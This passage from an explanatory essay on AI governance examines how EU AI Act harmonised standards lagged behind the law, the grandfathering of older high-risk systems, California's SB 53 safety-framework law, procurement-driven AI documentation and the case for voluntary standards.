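Agencies had little reason to use OSI because few others did. A law on AI safety faces a different obstacle, because a safety standard may cost a company more than it returns even if everyone adopts it. In the earlier example of two AI companies, the shortfall was 0.5, so the penalty for ignoring the standard has to average more than 0.5 per violation. If regulators catch only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 5.

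### What a harmonised standard does

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets credit or controls a medical device. Many of these requirements are general. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act does not say how to measure accuracy.

The Commission asks European standards bodies to supply the details. Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* that these bodies have technical expertise that lawmakers lack, and can update a standard more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Politicians may also be glad to leave a sensitive question to a technical committee.

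The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews a finished draft and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

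Following the standard remains voluntary, but a company that uses another method must itself show that it meets the law's requirements. Suppose following the standard costs 2 and proving compliance another way costs 3. Without a law, a company might do neither. If it expects regulators to enforce the law, it will choose the standard because it is the cheaper way to comply.

### The law was ready before the standards

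In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. At a committee meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission stressed that it urgently needed the overdue standards, and CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* described the drafts as varying in maturity.

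The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 29 June, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed them, Pala (2026) reported for the news agency Anadolu. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The first harmonised standard arrived 11 weeks after that deadline. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October. The standard, EN 18286:2026, describes a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI systems. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, which requires companies to have such a system.

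The other standards were still in development in October. They cover subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Quality management probably came first because it is a well-established problem, the kind Roberts and Ziosi expected formal bodies to handle best. Companies have had quality management standards for decades, but nobody has comparable experience of measuring whether a language model is accurate enough.

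| Duty | Starts | Standard or code available | Treatment of older systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and copyright policy for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Code of practice | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Code of practice | Had until 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 | One harmonised standard, with the rest in development | Mostly exempt unless the design changes significantly |
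| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same | The same |

The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, show that a law can take effect without harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It had pointed developers to a code of practice instead, but the European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. The code therefore gives developers guidance, but less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would.

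The new dates for high-risk systems are fixed, whether or not the standards have been published. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore warns companies not to count on another extension. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start some months after it declared the standards ready, or on the present dates at the latest. That would have spared companies from complying without standards, but it would also have given those with seats on the drafting committee a reason to work slowly.

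Fixed dates remove that incentive, but they may leave companies too little time to apply a standard. If the Commission publishes a reference to the accuracy standard in September 2027, makers of hiring software will have three months to apply it. The EU would then have to enforce requirements that few companies knew how to meet, or postpone them again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay doesn't change those demands.

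### Who writes the standards

Because a harmonised standard has legal effect, the people who draft it have some influence over what the law means in practice. The CEN-CENELEC committee that drafts the AI standards does not publish its agendas, minutes or membership list. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies dominated the committee and that the Commission had not ensured a fair balance of interests.

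The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed secrecy in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president. She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised a public interest in seeing finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants.

In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve more civil society groups. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she announced that she had asked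 the Commission to get the standards bodies to work more openly.

Published minutes would help outsiders find out whether a company had weakened a requirement, but a small charity would still lack the staff to attend years of meetings. Companies might also speak less frankly if their words were published, though publishing a list of members carries little risk of that.

The Commission can also influence the drafts by taking part in working groups. Hennessy and Mügge, who drew on policy documents and ten interviews, report that by its own admission it has intervened in exceptional ways and participated actively in these groups, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standards more broadly. But the Commission has a good reason to take part, since engineers have no special authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

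### Protecting systems already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. According to Legal 500, regulators are to judge this by type and model, which suggests that a company can go on selling an unchanged model after the deadline.

The exemption protects an installed base, much as existing users could keep using IPv4 while newcomers bore the burden of IPv6. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system released before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if nobody alters it substantially. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole that encourages companies to release their riskiest systems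 early, since those have the most obligations.

Suppose a company makes hiring software, and meeting the Act's requirements would cost it 100. It has to pay this if it releases the software in January 2028, but not if it releases an unfinished version in November 2027. It therefore gains by rushing unless the early release costs it more than 100 in lost sales or repairs.

Once the software is exempt, the company also has a reason not to improve it. Suppose a redesign would cost 40 and bring in 125, for a gain of 85. If the redesign ends the exemption, the company also has to pay the 100 and ends up 15 worse off, so it keeps the old design. A competitor that already complies would make the same improvement. The abandoned redesign might have made the first company's software fairer to applicants.

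Soares's article appeared in April 2026, before the EU adopted the amendment, and the critics were predicting what companies would do. The effect may be small. AI companies change their products often, so many systems could lose the exemption within a year or two if regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change. Some customers may also refuse to buy software that does not meet the Act's requirements.

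The case for the exemption is that retroactive duties can be very burdensome. A developer may no longer have records of how it collected its training data, and a hospital might have to stop using a device while the manufacturer produced new documents. A company also could not have designed a system in 2025 to follow standards that did not exist. Exempt systems still have to comply with other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination.

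These reasons are stronger for a medical device than for hiring software that runs on the developer's own servers. They also justify extra time better than they justify a permanent exemption. The Act already gives extra time to systems for public authorities, which must comply by the end of 2030 even if their design does not change. A similar deadline for private users would let companies replace old systems gradually and limit the benefit of releasing a system early.

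### Who has to label AI-generated content

The Act treats older generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video, much more strictly. Since August 2026, makers of generative systems have had to mark the output in a form that software can read, and systems already on the market got only four extra months. The stricter treatment is reasonable because a company that runs an image generator online can usually add a mark for all its users at once.

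According to Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules*, the EU requires companies that make generative AI to mark its output. Businesses that use it have to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and Mondaq expects it to become a benchmark for regulators and customers.

The marking duty applies to the companies that make AI tools, but those companies had already done more of their part than the platforms where people post the output. In the earlier Content Credentials example, getting every camera maker to take part raised the share of photographs with an intact record only from 19% to 24%, because most platforms still did not. A law that covers only image generators has the same limitation.

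The marking duty does not require platforms to keep the mark on uploaded files. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, can require the largest platforms to reduce the risks from deepfakes, and labels are one way to do so. Marks could also become more useful to platforms as more files carry them. It is too early to measure either effect, because older systems had until 2 December to comply.

### California's law on safety frameworks

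California legislated before anyone had agreed on a standard. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also explain how they take national and international standards into account. The law defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

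Many of these companies had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework. SB 53 added a legal penalty for failing to publish one, and for making false statements about following it. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

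SB 53 removes one advantage of being careless, since a developer can no longer publish strict rules and quietly ignore them. But developers still write their own rules, and if breaking a precise promise can lead to a fine, a cautious lawyer may recommend a vague one. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause. It cited competition and a lack of effective regulation, so this is not evidence that the law caused the change, but it does show that a developer can still promise less under SB 53.

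The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its high-risk requirements. If a six-week delay would cost a developer tens of millions of dollars, it would need other reasons to keep its promise, such as its reputation or the risk of repeated violations.

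SB 53 therefore spreads the practice of publishing a framework but does not make the frameworks alike. It lets regulators and researchers compare what companies promise, which may help them write a common standard later. The computing threshold may need regular revision, because developers could learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

### Starting with government purchases

A government can also act as a customer. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose giving every AI system a "nutrition label", a file that software can read. It would report the system's intended use, test results, known limitations, energy consumption and data sources in a standard format. Each country would apply its own legal limits to the same information.

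In one example, a system ranks job applications. According to its file, the least favoured age group passes the screening at 82% of the rate for the most favoured group, just above the 80% rule of thumb used in the United States. A country with a different rule could reject the system based on the same number.

Wasi and colleagues expect the format to spread in six stages:

1. Large public buyers, such as the US Department of Defense and EU agencies, require the file in their contracts.
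2. Cloud providers build the format into the services through which customers obtain AI models.
3. Open-source developers write free tools that create and check the files.
4. Smaller countries adopt the format because designing their own would cost more.
5. ISO and IEC approve it as a formal standard.
6. Specialists add modules for fields such as healthcare and finance.

They expect the first stage within one or two years and cloud providers to converge after about three. ISO and IEC might approve the format within four or five years, but the plan does not depend on their approval. They compare this timeline with those of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took six years to go from proposal to enforcement, and ISO 27001, an information security standard, which took roughly a decade to become common in large companies.

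The EU's AI Act created legal duties first and left the standards for later. This plan nearly reverses that order, since a formal standard comes only after buyers and sellers have used the format for years. OSI suffered from the lack of such experience.

Their main precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Without a treaty, an American executive order and later purchasing rules made it a common requirement for suppliers. It suits procurement better than OSI or IPv6 did because the buyer receives a document and doesn't have to switch anything on. However, an agency can collect these documents without reading them, just as it could buy OSI without using it.

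A list of components is also much easier to check than a claim about how a model behaves. Wasi and colleagues propose that developers sign the file digitally, which shows that nobody has altered it since but not that the developer chose a fair test. They also propose that independent auditors repeat the tests on the same data, and acknowledge that without outside checks the files could become "compliance theater".

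Procurement probably works better on companies that want government contracts than on those that earn nearly all their money elsewhere. Like the hospital chain described earlier, a single agency has limited influence over the developers of the most capable models. Several governments asking for the same file would have more influence, and suppliers wouldn't have to fill in a different form for each.

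### The case for leaving it to the market

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that voluntary standards written by private bodies are the best realistic way to govern AI. They object to comparing this approach with a perfect regulator, since real regulators also lack expertise, react slowly and make mistakes.

Their central argument is that companies can reject a bad voluntary standard but have to obey a bad law. Competition between standards can show which one works. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main wireless link between personal devices and local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies compete too. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the IETF and set up the World Wide Web Consortium.

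Mueller and Yoo also point to governments' poor record of choosing technology. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that gave the authorities a way to read messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. This is good evidence that a government can choose badly, but weaker evidence about whether compulsion works, because private companies did not have to use the chip.

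A more serious weakness in the comparison with Wi-Fi is that people who chose Wi-Fi got the faster connection themselves, so their choices favoured the better product. The factories on the river would choose the cheapest filter that satisfied their customers, even if it hardly cleaned the water. When most of the benefit goes to outsiders, competition between standards may favour the one that requires the least of its adopters.

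Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that voluntary standards do not bind anyone and that companies can shape them to suit themselves. They think carefully designed standards bodies and government support can manage both problems. But there is still little evidence that such support will be enough. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates remain rare three years after the standard was published, and the voluntary accords of 2026 carry no legal penalties.

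The risk of companies capturing a standard is not a good reason to prefer the EU's method, though, because private bodies write the EU's standards too. Mueller and Yoo present the AI Act as an example of traditional regulation, but its technical details come from the kind of committee they recommend. The two methods differ after publication, because customers can ignore a captured voluntary standard, whereas a captured harmonised standard gives its users a legal advantage until the Commission withdraws it.

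### The risk of requiring a standard too early

A legal requirement can make a poor standard hard to replace. Companies train staff and buy tools to meet it, and auditors learn to check compliance, so both have reasons to resist a new one. But while lawmakers wait for a better standard, people suffer harm that even a mediocre one would have prevented.

In a hypothetical example, the best test available today would prevent harm worth 10 a year, while a better test, ready in three years, would prevent 16. The table excludes companies' compliance costs.

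| Policy | Harm prevented over ten years |
|---|---|
| Wait three years, then require the better test | 112 |
| Require today's test now and replace it after three years | 142 |
| Require today's test now and replace it after eight years | 112 |
| Require today's test now and never replace it | 100 |

Acting now is better than waiting if the government can replace the test within eight years. Before a government makes a standard compulsory, it should therefore consider how it will revise it later. In the EU, 41 months passed between the Commission's request and the first harmonised standard. A revision should take less time, but the Commission would still have to review the new version and publish a reference to it.

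Wasi and colleagues accept that early rules could lock in poor designs, and suggest dividing a standard into modules so that a committee could update one part, such as the test for bias, without reopening the rest. They also describe a "comply or explain" rule, under which a company may depart from a standard if it publishes its reasons. Such a rule would suit tests of AI behaviour, for which they consider current methods "fragmented and underdeveloped". For now, a regulator could require developers to test their models and publish the results. It could then specify a particular test once researchers had shown that it predicts harm.

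Requiring hiring software everywhere to use one measure of bias would be riskier, given the technical and legal problems with fairness standards described earlier. By contrast, the formats for marking AI-generated images already exist, and anyone can upload a marked file to check how a platform handles it. A law requiring large platforms to read the main formats and preserve the marks would put pressure on the companies that have done least so far. If a better format appeared, platforms could support it alongside the old ones.
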